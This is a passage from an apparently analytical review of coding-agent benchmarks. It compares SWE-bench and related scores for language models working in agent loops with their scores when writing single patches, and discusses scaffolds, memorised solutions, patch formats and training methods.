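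Vals AI, a company that compares models, has run nearly all its tests in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. On its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026), GPT-5 resolved 69.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 97.0%, the best result as of September 2026. The biggest gains were on long tasks. Of the 42 tasks that annotators expected to take an engineer one to four hours, GPT-5 resolved 26% and Claude Opus 5 90%. Because the scaffold was the same, the improvement must come mainly from the models and from how much work they did on each task. Claude Opus 5 used 1.09 million tokens per task, nearly twice as many as GPT-5 and about 14 times as many as Agentless had used with GPT-4o on the shorter bugs of SWE-bench Lite. It still cost only $1.29 per task, because tokens have become much cheaper.

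A single-patch score for Claude Opus 5 would show how much of this success depends on the loop, but none was found for it or for any other leading model of 2026. The newest pairs of scores found are in *Kimi K2*, from July 2025. AnotherWrapper's *Swe Bench Verified Agentless*, a website that ranks published pipeline scores, still had Kimi K2 in first place in August 2026 with 51.8%. That ranking is incomplete, because Moonshot's own report gives 53.0% for Claude Opus 4. Developers still use Agentless to test base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench AgentLess Repair* lists four such scores from January 2026, between 9.4% and 30.8%, but base models are not expected to perform like finished products.

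SWE-bench Pro would suit this comparison better because its fixes are larger, and a pipeline that searches only once for the code to change should struggle more with them. But no SWE-bench Pro result for the same model with and without a loop has been found either.

### Differences between one agent loop and another

The same model can perform very differently in different agent loops. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) ran recent models on SWE-bench Verified in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a commercial coding agent. The table compares the paper's results with those of Vals AI.

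| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Copilot CLI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 87.2% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 83.6% | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.4% | 77.4% | 18.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 93.4% | 88.4% | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.0% | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 80.6% | −1.0 |

GPT-5.6 Terra beats Claude Opus 4.8 by seven points in one loop and trails it by almost eight in the other. Differences in reasoning effort may explain part of this. Vals AI sets the token limit as high as each model allows, while a company selling a commercial product has reasons to save time and money. When Vals AI ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's agent, Codex, the model took under two minutes per task and resolved 76.4% of tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, it took seven minutes per task, cost twice as much and resolved 82.6%.

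Variation of this size is also common on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with scores in at least three scaffolds, and the median difference between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. The 14-point losses of Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1 are therefore about as large as the typical gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds. They are still evidence for the value of a loop, because four of the six models compared with and without one lost at least 13 points without it.

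Many entries on the SWE-bench leaderboards use several models, so they can't show how a single model performs in different set-ups. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) lists one that combines two versions of Claude with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other entries submit the most promising of several attempts, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2%, a third as much as it gained from working in a loop. Instructions can also affect scores. Epoch AI's prompt tells models not to modify the tests, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, because a model allowed to do so might rename a method and then fail the hidden tests with an otherwise correct solution.

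### Memorised solutions and the ceiling

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so a model's training data may include the fixes and tests. Early checks found little sign that this affected results. With the right files in the prompt, Claude 2 resolved 4.9% of the issues from before 2023 and 4.2% of the later ones, and Yang and colleagues found no relation between an issue's age and SWE-agent's success. These checks need issues newer than the model's training data. Every task in the benchmark dates from 2023 or earlier, so the checks no longer work for current models.

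The highest scores on SWE-bench Verified are a reason to suspect that models remember the original fixes. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found that at least one task in six had tests that reject some correct solutions. A model that scores 97% must pass at least four fifths of those tasks. It could do this by guessing the developers' choices, for instance from the style of the surrounding code, but remembering the original fix would make it easier.

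Memorised solutions would probably make the loss from limiting a model to a single answer look too small. Memory helps a single answer most on tasks that depend on files missing from the prompt, where single answers are otherwise weakest. The loss could therefore be larger on a company's private code, which no model has seen, than on SWE-bench.

Once agents resolve 97% of the tasks, better agents can hardly raise the score, but better single answers still can. The measured loss from using a single answer would therefore also shrink from year to year, even if agents were pulling further ahead on harder work. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because scores have reached this point. A low single-answer score for Claude Opus 5 would still be informative, since 60% would mean a loss of 37 points. A score of 95% would be ambiguous, because the model might have solved the tasks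 by reasoning or remembered the fixes, or the tasks might be too easy to need repeated steps.

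## Answering in one pass with the codebase in the prompt

In the single-patch runs in *Kimi K2*, each model had to find the code it needed to change, so the scores don't separate failed searches from failed repairs. Researchers can remove the search by putting the code in the prompt and asking for a patch. On real software projects, this comes closest to isolating what a model loses by answering in one pass, because a model that already has the code gives up little except the chance to run it. However, such experiments on SWE-bench Verified have produced scores from 0% to about 50%.

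### DirectSolve and SelectSolve

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, argued that SWE-bench does not really require exploration. A software project is available in full from the start, whereas an agent on the web has to open a page to find out what it contains. About 98% of the projects on GitHub would fit into the two million tokens that Gemini 1.5 Pro could read at once.

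Their method, DirectSolve, first shortens the code. A program removes comments, tests and files in other languages, which raises the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that fit into the prompt from 21% to 85%. If a project is still too large, the model uses the file names to rank the files from most to least promising, and the program includes as many as fit, in that order. This step kept the files that needed changing in 98.8% of cases. The model then gets the issue and the code in one prompt, copies out the passages it considers relevant, reasons about the bug and writes its edits. It cannot open another file or run anything.

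SelectSolve uses two model calls. A long-context model reads the codebase and picks six files, then a second model writes the patch using only those files. This let the researchers use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was better at programming than Gemini 1.5 Pro but could not read a whole codebase. The table compares both methods with Agentless and with the agent loop in OpenHands.

| Model that writes the patch | DirectSolve | SelectSolve | Agentless | OpenHands |
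|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 39.2% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | not run | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not run | 48.6% | 45.2% | 58.0% |

Both Gemini models did better without tools than in either scaffold, but the comparison is somewhat biased against the scaffolds. Agentless could not parse many of Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies and scored only 11% with that model until the researchers adapted it. They made no similar changes to OpenHands, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's 18.8% score there probably understates what the model could do in a loop.

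The DirectSolve scores in the table also do not come from single bounded answers, because the model wrote eight patches for each issue and a program chose one by running tests and majority vote, as in Agentless. On a random sample of 100 tasks, without the tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51%. These are better estimates of what one answer can achieve, although each has a standard error of about five points.

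When Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the 100 tasks fell from 32% to 9%. Other changes to the prompt, such as leaving the comments in the code or not asking the model to copy out the relevant passages, each lowered the score by four or five points, which could be chance. So when an experiment asks for a patch without any reasoning, a low score may be due more to the lack of reasoning than to the lack of a loop.

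The best agents of May 2025 still scored much higher. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 in a loop that month, 22 points above the best DirectSolve score, though part of that difference comes from the model. Results for a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, give a fairer comparison. It resolved 48.6% of issues with SelectSolve, 58.0% in OpenHands and 63.2% in SWE-agent with improved tools. Its score was therefore 9 to 15 points lower without a loop, even with eight patches to choose from.

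Gemini may have lost nothing because it was a relatively poor agent. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) ran several models in mini-SWE-agent on 500 difficult issues for which programmers had marked the code needed for a fix. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 36.4% and GPT-5 resolved 47.2%. Gemini also failed more often to use relevant code it had already found, which would leave it less to gain from searching for itself.

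Answering in one pass also cost more. DirectSolve cost $2.60 per issue, compared with $0.87 for OpenHands and $0.25 for Agentless, because the model had to read so much irrelevant code. Storing the processed codebase for reuse would lower the cost to about $0.73, but only when several questions concern the same version of the code.

### The 64,000-token experiment

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, obtained far worse results with much shorter prompts. For 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, they collected code by keyword search and added every file that the human fix had changed, up to 64,000 tokens in total. They then asked the models for a patch in one answer. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, fixed none of the issues, and the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7%.

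GPT-5-nano, which resolved 31% of 100 issues in mini-SWE-agent, was the only model that Raju and colleagues tested both in that loop and on the long prompts. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 (30.3%) and Qwen3-32B (15.2%) in the loop, but lacked the computing power to run them on the long prompts. *Lita* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 47.6% for Qwen3-Coder-30B in another loop, OpenHands, on all 500 tasks, which suggests that the model loses about 40 points when it answers in one pass.

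Many of the patches failed before they could be tested. The models wrote them in the standard "diff" format, in which each block of changes has a header giving the line where it starts and the number of lines it covers. If those numbers are wrong, the patch may not apply. GPT-5-nano got them wrong in a patch for the plotting library Matplotlib. Other patches contained edits to files that did not exist.

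Raju and colleagues concluded that the models could not reason reliably over long prompts, and that agents succeed by splitting the work into short steps. Whole agent runs usually stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones. This difference is weak evidence that length hurts performance, because harder issues also take longer.

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on length. Its benchmark includes bug fixes with prompts of different sizes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 29% to 3% as the prompts grew. Raju and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on these tasks, at 22%, while open models stayed below 10%.

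### Why the results differ

Differences in model strength explain only part of the disagreement between these results. GPT-5-nano in a loop and Gemini 1.5 Pro in Agentless scored about the same, at 31% and 32%, but with single answers GPT-5-nano scored zero and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51% with DirectSolve and 22% on LongCodeBench. The tasks were different, but a 29-point gap for one model suggests that how researchers build the prompt matters a great deal.

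Prompt length cannot be the main reason for the zero, because DirectSolve's prompts were about twenty times as long as those of Raju and colleagues. The content and order of the text may matter more. With prompts of a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32% when the files that needed changes came first, 26% when they came last and 28% when they were placed randomly. DirectSolve started with the files most likely to need changes. Raju and colleagues filled their prompts with search results that shared words with the issue, which may distract a model more than obviously unrelated files do.

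Qwen3-Coder-30B does not reason at length before it answers, which could be largely why it scored only 7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored a similar 9% without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5-nano is a reasoning model, so its score of zero needs another explanation.

The most likely explanation is the patch format. DirectSolve asks the model to quote the lines it wants to replace and then write the new ones, so there are no line numbers to get wrong. Dai and colleagues compared two editing formats in the same agent, on programming exercises in several languages. GPT-4o solved 19.8% of the exercises when it had to write diff blocks and 45.8% when it could replace one piece of text with another. GPT-5 solved 94.9% with diff blocks and 96.0% with text replacement. An awkward format can greatly lower a weaker model's score while barely affecting a strong model's.

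Raju and colleagues don't report how many patches failed to apply, so formatting could explain some or all of GPT-5-nano's failure. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) do report this number in *SWE-GPU-Bench*, for a benchmark of 417 tasks from 30 projects that run on graphics processors. For a single answer, the model gets the task description and the full text of the files that the human fix changed. In the agent loop, it gets the whole project and can compile and run the code.

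For the six earlier models that Chen and colleagues tested both ways, the table uses these counts to make the same rough estimate as for GPT-4 Turbo's malformed patches on SWE-bench Lite. The estimate again assumes that repaired patches would pass the tests as often as the well-formed ones did.

| Model | Single answer | Patches that applied | Single answer if all had applied | Agent loop | Share of the gap due to format |
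|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 20.4% | 77.1% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 48% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 12.9% | 52.2% | 24.7% | 33.0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14.4% | 68.4% | 21.1% | 27.0% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.0% | 51.7% | 21.3% | 29.0% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.1% | 41.6% | 19.5% | 26.5% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.6% | 75.6% | 11.4% | 26.3% | 16% |

For five of the six models, about half the gap or slightly more comes from patches that did not apply. As with GPT-4 Turbo, this share is probably an overestimate. A program could catch nearly all of these errors by trying to apply the patch and returning the error message to the model once. That would no longer be a bounded answer, but the model would not need to explore the project or run any code.

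### Tasks where a loop adds little

Self-contained problems should need repeated steps the least. HumanEval, an old benchmark of 164 short Python functions, is a simple test of this. Dai and colleagues ran it in OpenHands and in Lita, their own lightweight agent, and recorded the success rate after one turn and within 30 turns.

| Model | Agent | One turn | Thirty turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Lita | 84.8% | 98.2% |
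| GPT-4.1 | OpenHands | 94.5% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Lita | 94.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenHands | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lita | 95.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands | 97.0% | 100% |

Most of the gains are small. The largest is GPT-4.1's 13 points in Lita, but the model's one-turn score was almost ten points higher in OpenHands than in Lita, so the extra turns in Lita mostly made up for a low one-turn score. GPT-4o did worse with more turns, falling from 51.2% to 43.6%. Such low scores on easy problems suggest that it struggled with the agent's tools. The one-turn scores also come from runs in an agent's scaffold, so a plain request for the function might do better.

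The results were different on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. Aider, a coding tool with a fixed workflow, gives the model a second attempt after a failed test. Claude Opus 4 solved 70.7% of the exercises this way and GPT-5 solved 86.0%. With up to 50 turns in Lita, they solved 96.4% and 96.0%. The exercises are self-contained, but the tests give fast and exact feedback that a model can use over repeated attempts. The agents apparently could run the tests that decided the score, so they could keep trying until they passed. On SWE-bench, the scoring tests are hidden, and an agent has to judge for itself when it has finished.

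Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* that most models did worse working in a loop than answering directly. They removed single methods from Django, a web framework that supplies almost half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and asked models to write them again from a description. For a direct answer, the prompt contained the rest of the file. For the loop, the model worked in SWE-agent, where it got the path to the file and had ten steps to open it, write the method and submit. The two SWE-agent-LM models are versions of the Qwen models that other researchers had trained on records of agents fixing bugs.

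| Model | Direct answer | SWE-agent, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%. The remaining difference of three points is about 11 of the 359 methods, which could be chance. So once this model had enough steps, the loop made no clear difference to how well it wrote methods. Half of the methods were four lines or shorter, and the description and the file usually contained everything needed. The smaller SWE-agent-LM model is an exception because it had partly lost the ability to answer directly, and often wrapped its code in tags that the scoring program could not read.

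Shibaev and colleagues also gave models a file with one broken method and the error report from Django's tests, and asked them to repair the method in a single answer. GPT-5 fixed 79.7% of the methods and Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 78.3%. So a designer can supply some execution feedback in advance by running the existing code and putting the result in the prompt.

### The loss for newer models

All the single-answer patches from the newest models in SWE-GPU-Bench applied and compiled. Because formatting errors no longer lower their scores, these models allow a better test of what a loop adds once a model has the right files. The table gives scores for the five models that Chen and colleagues ran on the current version of the benchmark.

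| Model | Agent loop | Single answer | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Failure rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 58.3% | 49.2% | 9.1 | 16% | 1.2 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 58.0% | 47.6% | 10.4 | 18% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 56.7% | 38.5% | 18.2 | 32% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.3% | 24.3% | 31.0 | 56% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 21.4% | 21.9 | 51% | 1.4 |

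Four of these models score within three points of each other in a loop, but their scores with single answers range from 24% to 49%. A ranking of agents would not show this difference. GPT-6-Astra improved on GPT-5.6-Sol by less than two points in a loop and by almost 11 with single answers, which halved the drop in score between the two settings. This fits the prediction that better models lose less when the prompt contains the relevant files.

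The loss is smaller, and a single answer also uses far fewer tokens than the loop. On average, the five models processed about 47,000 tokens per task for a single answer and three million in the loop, 64 times as many. Most of the three million are earlier steps that the model rereads at every turn. GPT-6-Astra wrote about 5,600 tokens per task in single answers and 13,800 in the loop.

Execution feedback probably accounts for part of the remaining nine points, but the model also had more information in the loop. The single-answer prompt left out the files that use or support the code being changed, while an agent could read any of them. The agent also wrote more than twice as much, and the model might have caught some errors in a single answer of that length. But the single-answer prompt included which files to edit, so the loss from answering in one pass could be larger in ordinary use,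 where the model would have to find those files in the whole codebase.

Removing the loop seems to hurt most on changes that span many files. When the human fix changed one or two files, GPT-5.1-Codex's success rate fell by about a third, from 37.5% with the loop to 24.6% without it. When the fix changed five or more files, the rate fell by more than three quarters, from 21.4% to 4.8%. Chen and colleagues blame mismatches between files, which a compiler would report. The newest models no longer make errors that stop the code from compiling, so they may lose less on large changes, but the paper does not break down their scores by the number of files.

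Feedback seems to help models write correct patches more than it helps them find good ideas. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make code in three Python libraries run faster and use less memory without changing what it does. Given the right files and allowed one answer, the best of six models wrote patches that passed the correctness tests on 79.4% of the 102 tasks. In a loop of up to 50 steps, where they could run and time the code, the three models tested passed on 84.3% to 94.1%. But even in the loop, no model had a measurable effect on speed in more than 17.6% of the tasks, while human experts' changes did in 93.1%.

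A fixed pipeline may recover much of the performance lost by answering in one pass. On the 500 difficult issues in *CONTEXTBENCH*, GPT-5 resolved 45.2% with Agentless, a fixed pipeline, and 47.2% to 51.2% with four other scaffolds. The gap was much smaller than in the single-patch runs of 2025, perhaps because this test used the full version of Agentless.

The same benchmark could better separate the effect of having the right information from the effect of feedback. Its annotators marked the code needed for each fix, including code that the fix did not change. To check their selection, they gave GPT-5 only that code and several attempts at a patch, and accepted the selection as sufficient if at least one attempt passed the tests. The paper does not report how often a single attempt succeeded. That rate would measure how well GPT-5 does with all the necessary code but no feedback, and could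 be compared with its 47.2% in mini-SWE-agent.

The evidence is narrower for the leading models of 2026. SWE-GPU-Bench covers one specialised kind of software, and the only newest models for which it has pairs of scores are from OpenAI and DeepSeek. It tested one Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and only with single answers. The strongest model that Jiang and colleagues tried with a whole codebase in the prompt was Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025. A newer model might find the right files in such a prompt more reliably, but these experiments don't test that.

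## Experiments that train models for single answers or for many steps

The newest models in SWE-GPU-Bench lost 9 to 31 points when they had to answer once with the right files in the prompt. Part of that loss may come from too little training on single answers, because developers now train coding models inside agent loops. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in successful attempts. For example, *One to More, More to One* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on eight attempts at each task, with up to 150 actions per attempt, and used tests to score the final patch.

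Models can also start practising work in repeated steps earlier in training. Ordinary pretraining text contains almost no records of agents at work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes adding a small share of them during "mid-training", a stage between general pretraining and final fine-tuning. The open recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses 39.4 billion tokens of such records. Models also practise single answers, but mostly on mathematics and self-contained programming puzzles. A model trained this way may be worse at writing a patch for a large project in one attempt than it could have been with different training.

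### Before and after training in a loop

Several groups have trained the same open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to work as an agent. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, collected by Shibaev and colleagues and by Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) in *SWE-Dev*.

| Trained model | Scaffold | Before | After | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym-32B | OpenHands | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6 |
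| R2EGym-32B-Agent | R2E-Gym | 7.0% | 34.4% | 27.4 |
| SWE-Dev-32B | OpenHands | about 6.6% | 36.6% | 30 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | OpenHands | 7.0% | 37.2% | 30.2 |
| Skywork-SWE | OpenHands | 7.0% | 38.0% | 31.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | SWE-agent | 7.0% | 40.2% | 33.2 |

Shibaev and colleagues use a single starting score of 7.0%. An untrained model's score can vary a lot between scaffolds, so the gains are approximate.

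In most of this training, a smaller model learned to imitate the actions of a stronger model that had worked through software tasks in a loop. *SWE-smith* (2025), the source of SWE-agent-LM, built 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, and its published training set contains 5,016 trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues used trajectories by DeepSeek-V3. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) found that scores kept rising as the training set grew. Newer models gain as much or more. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose from 22.0% to 64.0%.

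Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could already program despite its starting score of 7%. It had written most of the missing Django methods correctly in a direct answer, and Shibaev and colleagues found that it also repaired 47.4% of the broken ones. Agent training did not consistently improve these scores. Skywork-SWE, SWE-agent-LM and R2EGym-Agent repaired only 40% to 42% of the broken methods, and OpenHands LM repaired 13.9%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, all four stayed within three points of the original model's 28.2%. Since their agent scores had risen about fivefold, they must have learned mostly how to work in repeated steps.

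Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct resolved only 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified when working in a loop, mainly because it wrote commands in the wrong format. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of their training tasks and trained it on the 6,548 runs that ended in a working patch, excluding the turns that had caused format errors. Its score rose to 20.5%, even though every training example came from the model itself.

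Tests on models that weren't trained to work in repeated steps underestimate how much performance drops when a model is limited to a single answer, because these models waste many of the steps they are given. This may have happened with Qwen3-235B in the Kimi K2 comparison.

### Rewarding one patch and rewarding a long run

Reinforcement learning can also train models to write a patch in a single answer. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta, 2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, using code changes from public projects. Each prompt contained a bug report, the full text of the files that the developers had changed, and some related files that they had not changed. Earlier models trained without these extra files had learned to edit every file they saw. The model reasoned and wrote its edits in one answer. It received −1 if the format was wrong, and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how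 closely the text of its patch matched the developers'.

This reward can be computed without running code, so Wei and colleagues could use projects whose tests are hard to set up. However, the reward is too low for a correct patch that is written differently from the original. The trained model still resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with a simplified version of Agentless, which generated 500 patches per issue and used tests to choose one. The model could also find files and write tests for the pipeline, although its reinforcement learning had covered only editing.

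In a loop, the reward is harder to assign because it arrives once, after dozens of actions. Golubev and colleagues gave a run 1 if the final patch passed the tests and 0 if it failed, minus a penalty for runs above a certain number of steps. They ran the model ten times on each task and compared each run with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If three of the ten runs succeed and none is long enough for a penalty, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each successful run then has an advantage of about 1.5, and each failed run about −0.65. Every token the model wrote in a run gets that run's advantage, and training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If an agent finds the right file at step 4 but ruins the fix at step 30, training discourages both steps equally. Finding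 the right file should appear more often in successful runs than in failed ones, but the model needs many runs to learn this.

If all ten runs in a group fail and get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, because no run's reward differs from the group's average. Before training, the model used by Golubev and colleagues had a pass@10 of 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so on tasks of that difficulty about 69% of groups would contain no success. Fine-tuning the model on its own successes reduced that share to 57%. The similarity score used by Wei and colleagues avoids much of this problem, since even 16 wrong patches will usually get 16 different scores.

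Golubev and colleagues eventually raised their model's score to 39.0% with reinforcement learning in the agent loop. This is close to the 41.0% that Wei and colleagues reached, but the base models differ, and Golubev's agent had one run per issue while Wei's pipeline could choose among 500 patches.

### Kimi-Dev

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Dev* (September 2025) connects the two kinds of training. The developers started with Qwen2.5-72B and first taught it the separate skills of a pipeline: finding the relevant files, editing them and writing tests. They did this by mid-training it on about 150 billion tokens, mostly from GitHub issues and code changes, and then training it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning on the same tasks.

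The last training stage used reinforcement learning and trained the model only to edit code and tests, with the files already chosen. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed the developers' tests and 0 otherwise. A new test earned 1 only if it failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix. As training continued, the model wrote longer answers and solved more tasks.

Kimi-Dev resolved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch per issue. It resolved 60.4% when it wrote 40 patches and 40 tests per issue and a program chose the patch with the best test results. Tests were more useful than extra patches, since three patches and three tests beat a majority vote among 40 patches.

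The developers then fine-tuned Kimi-Dev on the 5,016 trajectories from *SWE-smith* and ran it in SWE-agent. It resolved 48.6% in a single run, almost the same as the 48.0% it had achieved with a single patch. In a similar comparison, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 14 and 22.5 points lower without the loop. The loop probably adds little here because Kimi-Dev was trained heavily on single answers and only briefly on loops. In both comparisons, finding the files took separate calls, so 48.0% is not quite the score for a bounded answer.

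Adapted with only 100 trajectories, Kimi-Dev matched the best score that the original Qwen2.5-72B reached with all 5,016. To see which skills carried over, the developers used another model to mark the point in each run where the agent had finished its first fix but not yet tested it. They counted correct solutions at that point and at the end, over three runs of all 500 tasks.

| Model before agent fine-tuning | Correct at first fix | Correct at the end | Added by testing and revising |
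|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 484 of 1,500 (32%) | 578 (39%) | 94 |
| Kimi-Dev | 605 of 1,500 (40%) | 718 (48%) | 113 |

Kimi-Dev finished with 140 more correct solutions than the original model, and 121 of them were already correct at the first fix. Training on single answers had therefore made it better at writing the first fix when it worked in a loop. Testing and revising that fix added only six to eight points for each model. This gain underestimates the value of execution feedback, because the agents had usually run a script to reproduce the bug before they wrote the first fix.

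Kimi-Dev's training included some agent work as well as training for pipelines. About 10 billion tokens of its mid-training data were simulated agent sessions, in which the model could search and open files but not run code. The developers repeated this part four times, so it made up over a quarter of the total. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) gives clearer evidence for shared skills. In its experiments, models practised filling in missing pieces of code before agent training. They scored about three to five points higher on SWE-bench Verified than models given the same agent training without this practice, in the combinations of model and agent training that the paper compares.

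### More agent practice removes the advantage

In the *daVinci-Dev* (2026) experiments, Kimi-Dev's head start disappeared once the agent training was good enough. The paper compares models after fine-tuning on the *SWE-smith* trajectories and after fine-tuning on about 18,500 successful trajectories by GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model. All the models worked in SWE-agent.

| Starting model | *SWE-smith* trajectories | GLM-4.6 trajectories |
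|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Kimi-Dev | 48.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with *daVinci-Dev* mid-training | 46.4% | 58.2% |

Pipeline training added about ten points with the smaller set of trajectories and nothing with the larger one. It seems to replace some agent training without raising the score a model can reach with plenty of that training. With the larger set, Kimi-Dev scored about eight points higher as an agent than the 48.0% it had achieved with single patches. So the loss from confining essentially the same model to single patches grew from less than one point to about eight with more training in loops.

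The mid-training in the last row used records that kept the bug report, relevant files and successive edits together, as an agent would encounter them, but contained no results from running code. Such records also helped models trained on real agent runs. With mid-training on agent runs alone, the 72B model scored 47.1% without further fine-tuning. Adding records of Python code changes raised the score to 54.8%.

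### Practice with fewer turns

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how practice affects the loss. It uses programming problems on which a model can submit a complete program, see which tests fail and try again, up to ten times. Since each submission is a whole program, a model can in principle solve every problem in one turn.

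They trained two small Qwen3 models in the usual way, always with the full ten turns, and trained other copies with a turn limit that varied randomly from one to ten. The prompt included the limit. The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one of eight runs, both when the models had a quarter of the turns and when they had all of them.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Quarter of the turns | All ten turns | Difference in points |
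|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None in the loop | 34.0% | 48.3% | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Always ten turns | 29.2% | 59.0% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | One to ten turns | 38.1% | 61.2% | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None in the loop | 42.8% | 56.8% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Always ten turns | 31.5% | 66.5% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | One to ten turns | 45.5% | 66.8% | 21.3 |

Ordinary loop training more than doubled the difference, partly because it made the models worse when they had few turns. Training with varied turn limits reversed this decline without lowering the ten-turn score. It removed 39% of the difference for the larger model and 22% for the smaller one, so a measured loss can partly reflect how a developer trained the model.

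This seems to be because loop training mainly teaches models to recover from errors. Training that allows another turn puts less pressure on a model to get the first program right. Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same unfinished attempts before and after training and compared the next programs it wrote. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of cases, but in 67.3% when the researchers planted an error in the previous program.

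Even after training with varied turn limits, the models solved 21 to 23 percentage points fewer problems when given a quarter of the turns. This drop does not measure the inherent limit of single answers, because the shortest limit in the table still allows two or three submissions and only about a tenth of the varied training used a limit of one. Extra turns also provide both feedback and more attempts, and the models are far smaller than those companies sell.

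### Two explanations for the remaining loss

One explanation is that developers have not trained single-answer systems enough. Wei et al. and the Kimi-Dev developers got good results from single patches with modest base models, and the leading companies have much more computing power. If those companies used as much of it to train models on single patches for large projects as they use for agent runs, the models might learn to trace code more carefully, check more cases and make better guesses about unfamiliar libraries.

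The other explanation is that training cannot give a model a fact it can learn only by taking an action. In the earlier example of a bug report with two possible causes, training could bring a careless model up to the 70% limit but not past it.

A bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, illustrates both. Symbols in a new version had gained an attribute they should not have, and the person who reported it suspected "some parent class" but did not name it. Kimi-Dev's pipeline never picked the right file in 40 runs. Four agents, fine-tuned from Kimi-Dev and from earlier stages of its training, all reproduced the bug and found that their first fix had failed. Only the agent based on the final Kimi-Dev then printed a list of the parent classes, found the faulty one and repaired it. All four could have found the cause by running code, but only one had learned to make the right check. The pipeline's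 prompt lacked this information, but a model given all the relevant files might have found the class in a single answer by reading them.

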